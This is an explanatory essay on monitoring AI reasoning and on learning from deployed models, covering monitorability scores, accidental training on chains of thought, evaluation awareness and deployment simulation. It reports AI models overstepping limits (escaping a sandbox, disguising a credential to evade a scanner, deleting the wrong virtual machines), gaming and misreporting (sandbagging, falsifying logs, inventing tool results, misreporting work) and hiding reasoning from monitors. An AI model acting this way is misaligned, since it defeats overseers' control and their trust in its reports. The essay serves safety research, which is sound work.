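The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it does not flag cases that lack it. Suppose a monitor reads 100 transcripts in which a model cheated and 100 in which it did not. If the monitor flags 90 of the first group and clears 80 of the second, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

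A monitor that flags every transcript catches all the cheating, so its true positive rate is 1, but it clears no honest transcripts, so its true negative rate is 0. Its score is the product of the two rates, 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, although it would be right 99% of the time if only one transcript in a hundred involved cheating. Flagging by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score has to be well above 0.25 to mean much.

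A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If the monitor that scored 0.72 reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 involve cheating, it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again. They also warn that accuracy on ordinary cases may not show how well a monitor prevents harm, since most of the risk might come from an attacker or a misaligned model trying to evade it.

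In intervention tests, a model may also give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore sample the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 80% of attempts with the hint and 20% without, the hint's effect is 60 percentage points, and 60/80 = 75% of the hinted answers given with the hint can be attributed to it. The monitor's score accounts for that share, so the monitor isn't expected to detect the hint's influence in every case.

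When a hint has no real effect on a question, chance alone will make the effect look positive about half the time. The original method kept these false positives. This misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), where monitorability seemed to fall late in a frontier training run. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the questions qualify from about training step 600 onward, too few to report a score.

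The apparent fall was therefore a statistical artefact. But the correction does not show that the model stayed monitorable, because the model had mostly stopped responding to the hints, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. OpenAI expects this to become more common. As models misbehave less in controlled tests, those tests provide less evidence about whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour elsewhere.

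### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). That would fit the argument about working memory, since agreeing with someone takes little reasoning.

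Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer, and their performance improved faster with extra reasoning when they could see the model's chain of thought. Researchers could get more information from a model by asking it a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after it had answered. Reading the new chain of thought helped the monitor more than reading only the new answer, so the models' reasoning revealed things that their replies to the user did not.

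In the two frontier reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI says that two runs are limited evidence and that much more training could still reduce monitorability. Thezvi's *GPT 5.5* describes the monitorability of GPT-5.5, released in 2026, as mostly similar to that of past models, though OpenAI measured a decline later that year.

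Xiong and colleagues studied the same question in two much smaller open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and got less uniform results. They trained copies of each model on different kinds of task for up to 800 steps and measured g-mean² throughout. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Averaged over both models, training on instruction-following tasks raised the score by as much as 0.17 in those steps, and training on science by only 0.06. For one of the models, science training noticeably lowered monitorability on code and sandbagging.

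Xiong and colleagues also found that better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability, and that monitorability scores were consistently lower on harder questions. If the same holds for frontier models, monitoring will be weakest on the work that people most need help to judge. They link the early gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the written reasoning. This is a little worrying, because a higher score might then mean that the model mentions a hint more often, without its reasoning having become a better guide to how it decides.

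A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding. When the researchers compared models at equal levels of capability, they found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, and get similar capability with better monitorability.

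The smaller model needs more computing power to do this and may lose a little capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough because the researchers trained each model only once, one medium-sized model did not fit the pattern, and the capability tests resembled the training tasks. Developers also cannot substitute a smaller model for tasks that only their largest model can do.

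All of these results come from tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations may be unrealistic or affected by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The results may not show how well monitors would catch misbehaviour in real use.

### The chains of thought that OpenAI graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had broken its own rule against training on chains of thought. It scanned past training runs with a new automatic detection system and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. These graders were language models whose scores helped to set the rewards. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which such a grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or recorded attempts at a task.

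OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main lines of evidence: graders' access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

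The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. He wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the mistake would otherwise have given him about deploying these models. It ruled out a large, obvious effect, which had been plausible beforehand. He also had no major objection to how OpenAI measured monitorability.

But he did not accept that the evidence ruled out weak or rare effects. OpenAI had found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders that did not see it, but had slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. If the two graders that did not see the reasoning disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of the scores. In a very long training run, an effect of that size might still change what a model writes.

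In his most serious example, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded trajectories and gets a lower reward each time. It might learn to stop mentioning them but otherwise reason as before, which would leave the monitorability score unchanged. He put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be an early sign of such goals, and the problem might also spread to later models trained on the model's outputs.

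Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, an effect on 1% of the graded trajectories would involve about 1.5 billion of them, which he thought was more than in almost any research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. His argument about scale is weaker for the power-seeking example, which worried him most, because it would involve a tenth as many trajectories. (The review puts that example at 1.5 trajectories in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000.)

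OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately trained on chains of thought. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the amounts tested did not change various properties of the reasoning. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but he wanted similar experiments on rare mentions of misaligned goals, which might respond to training at a different speed.

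He added that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting, because several of OpenAI's claims rested on data it had not shared. But OpenAI had filled the most important gaps after seeing his first draft.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing it.

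A developer that prevented every such accident could still lose monitorability in other ways. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on flaws in their reasoning, and training on final answers can change the chain of thought even if no grader reads it. The reviewer thought it very plausible that both had affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading had. He advised outside campaigners and company staff not to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

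## What do deployed models show that laboratory tests miss?

The monitorability scores come from tests that researchers designed, as do most of the safety results a developer has before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, published by OpenAI in June 2026) describes three weaknesses of such tests. A test suite may leave out the uses that would make a new model misbehave. Developers also pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use. Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than it would elsewhere because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

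Conversations with real users avoid much of this, but any failures they reveal have already reached people. Much of OpenAI's recent work is aimed at getting similar evidence before release, or acting on it faster afterwards.

### Tests that models recognise

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They placed reasoning models in invented situations where the models could gain by being dishonest. In one, an agent records readings above a permitted limit, and its instructions strongly emphasise a goal that it can reach by falsifying the log. In another, the agent learns that if it scores well on a set of questions, its developers will remove its abilities and not deploy it. Researchers might wait years to see either situation in ordinary use, but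 in a laboratory they can create it on demand and change one detail at a time.

OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. The researchers found that this affected how often it misbehaved, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces the habit through o3's training. During a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight beyond the information in the scenario, rose on tests of ability as well.

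In the log test, the misconduct rate fell from 95.2% late in that stretch of training to 0.7% in the o3 that OpenAI released, and the metagaming rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Either later training had taught the model to behave well for the right reasons, or the model had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish these explanations. In the test with the questions, both rates rose, misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

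Williams and colleagues gave full records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 metagamed in 62% and 76% of samples in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

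Rates vary widely between the tests behind these averages. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the samples from the scheming tests, but one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied more than half of those samples and nearly all of the remarks. The rate was 4% or lower in 13 of the other 14 tests. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. The problem may be growing. Forkast reports, citing OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, metagamed in writing more often than GPT-5.5 on test and training tasks.

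### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a user has asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax return. Researchers can keep the conversation up to the third question, delete GPT-5.2's reply, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete what follows.
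2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a list of categories and a grading prompt for each. A grader model labels every reply, and the share it labels in a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

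The prompts are now representative of recent use, which addresses the selection problem. They also contain few signs of a test. The GPT-5.2 copies classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Coverage then depends on how many conversations the researchers can replay and how well the audit works.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their results cover much of ChatGPT use but not all. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns had not improved the forecasts much in preliminary experiments.

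They first checked whether the simulation predicted which way a rate would move from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual challenging prompts, which come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the models' failure rate on the prompts stayed at 0.0% while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

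Predicting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure the error as a factor, which is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low:

error = the larger of (forecast / real rate) and (real rate / forecast)

According to OpenAI, the median forecast error across releases was a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has that error when the real rate is 15, as does a forecast of 15 when the real rate is 10.

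Many rates barely change between releases, so a developer could also forecast well by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this simple forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. Its average score, based on how improbable the real counts were under each forecast, was no better. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful in categories where behaviour has changed a lot, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be.

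The simulation's forecast was close in one category and far off in another. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools, for instance by inventing a search result, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4 and the real rate was 207, so it predicted a threefold rise that the simple guess would have missed. GPT-5.2 had also stated as fact something its own reasoning had marked as untrue in 268 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 127 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 322, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have wrongly expected a large improvement.

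Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts they scored were therefore blind to the outcome, but not completed before deployment. According to the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had by then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. This somewhat weakens the case for the method, because one of its main attractions is that anyone with the data can check the forecasts later.

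To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as a tool that behaved unrealistically. Flaws in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. OpenAI regards this as good news because it expects improving the environment to be easier than predicting changes in what users ask. However, the four models in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

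### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 did sums with its browser tool and presented this as a search. This "calculator hacking" was the most frequent misbehaviour in any of the deployments OpenAI tracked, but few people would have thought to write a test for it.

The researchers later audited GPT-5.1 by having it answer conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and they identified calculator hacking as a new kind of misbehaviour. Ordinary questions were enough to bring it out, since GPT-5's users had not been trying to provoke anything. If OpenAI had run the audit before the release, it would have known about the behaviour.

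This is the best evidence that the method can find something unforeseen, but it is a single case of a common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the releases they studied, so they had nothing else to test the audit on.

Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error. The rate under GPT-5.2 was 11 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A method can thus reveal a behaviour in one model and badly underestimate it in another. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but after such an error it would be unwise to rely on that result without confirming it in real conversations.

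The simulation is likely to miss rarer failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The researchers suggest replaying a sample weighted towards risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the weighting. But if a new model can do things its predecessors could not, old conversations may contain no opportunity for it to do them.

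### Simulating what an agent's tools return

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. It reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and the results depend on the current state of the systems it uses. Researchers usually cannot reconstruct that state exactly. They also cannot run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

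Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Guessing would have led it to choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all.

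The 49.5% result shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference, but a more capable model might. OpenAI later ran a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, using that model as the judge, and it chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because both the agent and the judge had changed.

OpenAI used the method to estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. It rates misaligned actions from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one case, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so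 it ran its clean-up on three others, and work may have been lost.

This agreement is some of the better evidence for simulating agents, but OpenAI based the forecast partly on internal use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. That made the forecast less independent of the deployment than one based only on GPT-5.5's sessions.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, but outside researchers could use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models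 would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use. So even conversations that are two or three years old can expose a fault that is new to the model answering them. Individual forecasts were much less reliable than the average, with errors of up to a factor of about 11 in 95% of them. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents' work than for the rest. WildChat is mostly short chat, so an outsider would learn little from it about how an agent will behave over a long session.

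One of Sheahan and Carroll's results counts in favour of laboratory tests. They had models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in entirely artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

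If models rank in nearly the same order in ordinary conversations as under artificial provocation, laboratory tests may miss less than their critics suppose. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mainly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, and be a weaker measure of the serious misconduct Petri is meant to find. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right. They also note that an OpenAI model may have scored other OpenAI models too leniently.

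### Users' reactions as a clue

Developers have to find the bad conversations among millions of real ones, and a grader with a fixed list of categories will find only the problems on that list. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) instead used reasoning models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

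One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, so ChatGPT guessed, and the macro deleted entire rows. Nobody could have been sure from the code alone that this was a mistake, because that depended on what the user meant. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

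GPT-5 detected more of the real problems than the older, less capable o3 and o1 did, without a matching increase in false alarms, so this detection method may improve as models become more capable.

The search works best, though, when the user can eventually tell that something has gone wrong. The person with the deleted rows could see the damage. A user who receives a subtly flawed analysis and likes it will not become upset, and flattery may even improve her mood. Sheahan writes that the models also identified some faults that users seemed not to notice, but the models examined a conversation only if the user's mood had dropped for some reason. In one such case, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, a user wanted to polish a message asking someone for money, and the search flagged the conversation because the message described distress.

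### Watching OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can reach internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards. The company monitors them with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads each session in full, including the chain of thought, and rates its severity within 30 minutes of the session ending. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the first five months.

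In that time the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the same figures and adds that no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

The most common kinds of misbehaviour in deployment were getting round restrictions, misreporting work to the user and hiding uncertainty, each in less than 1% of traffic. Destructive actions and unauthorised transfers of data were rare. OpenAI had no confirmed cases in deployment of scheming, sabotage or sandbagging, the worst kinds of misconduct, and had seen them only in artificial tests.

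One explanation is that these models do not scheme when they do real work. OpenAI found no sign of aims beyond the user's task, but it could not yet say how much the monitor misses. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported, which gives some reassurance that it catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but much less that it catches what employees would not notice. It also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, though the company considers that test unrealistically easy.

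The monitoring was more informative about ordinary causes. One agent met an access error, guessed that security software was blocking it, and tried several ways to disguise its actions before finding a permitted solution. The developer's instructions had inadvertently encouraged this. After OpenAI rewrote them, the behaviour became less frequent but did not stop. In another session, an automated loop kept asking a model for the time. After many repetitions, the model began sending instructions back to the loop, some of them destructive. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to a deliberate attack, and it is hard to imagine anyone designing a test for it in advance.

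### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company withdrew access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples of the misbehavior.

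In one incident, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission. It was blocked by a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It told the user that it was evading the scanner and said the same in its reasoning.

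OpenAI's safeguards had examined actions one at a time, but several actions that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. Tests built for shorter tasks missed this because the model's persistence matters most over hours of work. However, the contest run was an internal evaluation, and the second example also involved an evaluation system. So some of what OpenAI learned from "deployment" came from a model doing a scored task with realistic tools and plenty of time, and a laboratory could reproduce much of that.

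OpenAI built new adversarial tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model was permitted to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

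OpenAI also states that better scores on the tests made from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. The case for learning from deployment depends on this claim, but the company published no figures for it. Because it had introduced several changes together, even a clear improvement in use would not separate the effect of the training from that of the new monitor.

Such scores can also improve without the model becoming safer. A developer that turns every failure it catches into a test, then trains until the model passes, may favour models that behave well only when they expect to be watched. OpenAI raises this possibility in its work on metagaming and says it has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests drawn from real use.

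After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model very hard security problems and plants an easier, forbidden target nearby. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, mounted none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol.

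The two results point in the same direction, so overfitting to a single test is a less likely explanation. The simulation is weaker evidence, though, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour there by judging the chain of thought, and found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in it. Some of Astra's misbehaviour may therefore have gone unflagged.

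## Why might this evidence carry over to systems smarter than their overseers?

In nearly all the incidents OpenAI has described, somebody could eventually tell that the model had misbehaved. Anyone who relies on this evidence has to explain what it teaches about a model whose misbehaviour nobody can recognise. Statements by OpenAI and its researchers contain the makings of an answer, which has five premises:

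1. Real systems fail in ways that theory and toy experiments did not predict, and developers can check their forecasts about real systems.
2. AI becomes more capable in steps, so each generation is evidence about the next.
3. Advances in alignment have come together with advances in capability.
4. Current models already exceed their reviewers in some fields, so studying them is partly the superalignment problem itself.
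5. Better-aligned models can help with the research that later models will require.

The argument works like a proof by induction. Developers learn to align one generation of models. The next generation is similar enough for most of the lessons to carry over, and the aligned generation is capable enough to help with whatever is new. If every step succeeds, people never have to supervise, without help, a system far smarter than they are.

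### Failures that nobody predicted

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) rejects "working backward from hypothetical end states" in favour of small steps and continuous testing. In 2026, OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its long-running model, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

Calculator hacking and the model that spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox both support this. The details of both cases were surprising, but alignment researchers had long expected that models rewarded for results would sometimes cheat and that persistent ones would work around restrictions. Observing real use showed what form the failures took, how often they happened and what triggered them, which engineers need to know to fix them.

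Forecasts about real models are also easier to check than most claims about superintelligence. Williams and colleagues could compare theirs with real conversations. But the team used the same automated graders for the forecast and the outcome. If the graders cannot detect some kind of failure, they will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate.

This premise would be much weaker if, over several releases, real use revealed nothing that laboratory tests had missed, or if forecasts of a new model's behavior were repeatedly no more accurate than assuming it would behave like the old one. For now, the premise justifies giving production-linked studies a large share of a company's safety staff and compute, but it does not show that those staff would learn how to supervise work they cannot judge.

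### Small steps between generations

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing successive systems and learning from each one "iterative deployment". In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted experience with less powerful systems so that people would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". The essay describes AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is generally smarter than humans.

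OpenAI's 2025 statement contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. If it comes as a sudden jump, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. If it is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection concerns when to release a model, so even if he is right, lessons from one generation could still apply to the next.

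Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but blogs in a personal capacity, assumes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that superhuman systems will be, to a significant extent, "scaled-up versions of our current models". He therefore concludes that lessons from current models are relevant to later ones, and he doubts that a safety method will work on future systems if it shows no sign of working now. This doubt challenges superalignment researchers, though weak-to-strong training partly answers it because it already worked, to a degree, on GPT-4-level models.

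Some findings about neural networks still hold after large changes in the technology. In 2013, researchers first described adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give the wrong answer. Since then, networks have come to be pretrained at large scale and can learn a task from a few examples, but they remain vulnerable, and training on such inputs is still the main partial remedy. Defenders of empirical work also point to molecular biology, where studies of bacteria and the viruses that infect them revealed mechanisms that also operate in far more complex organisms.

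Biologists who study simple organisms to learn about complex ones already know a good deal about the complex ones, and all life on Earth shares an ancestry. An observer who had only ever seen bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two. Alignment researchers are closer to that observer's position because they have no superintelligence to compare with current models, so they need a reason to expect each finding to carry over. There is one for chain-of-thought monitoring, at least on hard tasks, because transformers need written text as working memory for long calculations. It is harder to name a comparable reason why scheming should stay rare.

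The steps may also be large, as the long-running model's persistence suggests. Pachocki expects systems in the next few years to bring capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" compared with recent ones, and to drive more of their own development. In 2023 OpenAI thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. How well the premise holds therefore depends partly on how fast developers choose to advance.

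Even small steps have to be very reliable. Suppose the lessons from one generation have a 95% chance of being enough to align the next, independently each time. Over ten generations, the chance that they are enough every time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers can improve those odds by repairing the failures they notice in time.

The clearest evidence against gradual learning would be a safety property that stayed stable for several generations and then collapsed in the next, with no warning in the earlier results. If no such break occurs, gradual learning is the premise that best supports the claim that production-linked studies can answer superalignment's question, because it connects the systems people can study to those they cannot. But OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

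### Alignment progress that came with capability progress

Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has "generally been very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which advances in reasoning models made possible. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models", and added that safety progress should grow relative to capability progress.

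His first example has a more mixed history than this suggests. Researchers tried learning from human feedback on simulated robots and video games years before anyone used it to train a chatbot. Work on language models made the method practical, but a toy setting was good enough for developing it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a better example, though luck played a part. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) describes it as fortunate that models reason in natural language rather than in opaque vectors. It warns that training can put pressure on the text, that the text could drift away from legible English, and that developers could move to models that reason without writing anything down. Capability research could cause any of these, so it might remove the monitoring method it made possible.

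More training can also damage alignment directly. Pachocki says models can pick up broadly aligned ways of thinking from their pretraining data. But if developers train a model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to suit the goal, much as people rationalise. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving a model from outside OpenAI. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater capability does not always reduce alignment. But he warns that progress on alignment that generalises may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

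A major alignment advance that did not depend on frontier models would count against the premise, as would several capability advances in a row that brought no new alignment method. Even if the premise is true, it is a weak reason to replace superalignment research, because access to the most capable models helps both kinds of research. The Superalignment team also needed GPT-4-level models for its weak-to-strong experiments and its code critic.

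### Models that already exceed their reviewers

Barak makes this claim most directly in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks developers have "arguably gone past the level" at which reliable, scalable human supervision can keep models safe, but can still improve alignment. Progress did not stall when human feedback stopped being enough. He connects this with the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far.

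In a well-documented case from 2026, OpenAI paused a long-running model. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The conjecture holds that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The same model also evaded a security scanner, and OpenAI concluded from this that such a model can learn "the blind spots of an approval system".

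In two cases the model was better than people at producing the work, but people could still judge it, so these cases cover only part of the superalignment problem. Mathematicians can check the steps of a disproof that they could not have found. In the public contest to train a language model in fewer steps, the model invented a new schedule for adjusting the learning rate. Contestants could see that it worked by counting the training steps, and several later record-setting entries cited the schedule, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

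The overseers could judge the model's misconduct, which it had openly described. The monitor that OpenAI added to follow whole sessions improves oversight, but it does not help with work that an overseer cannot evaluate even when she can see all of it.

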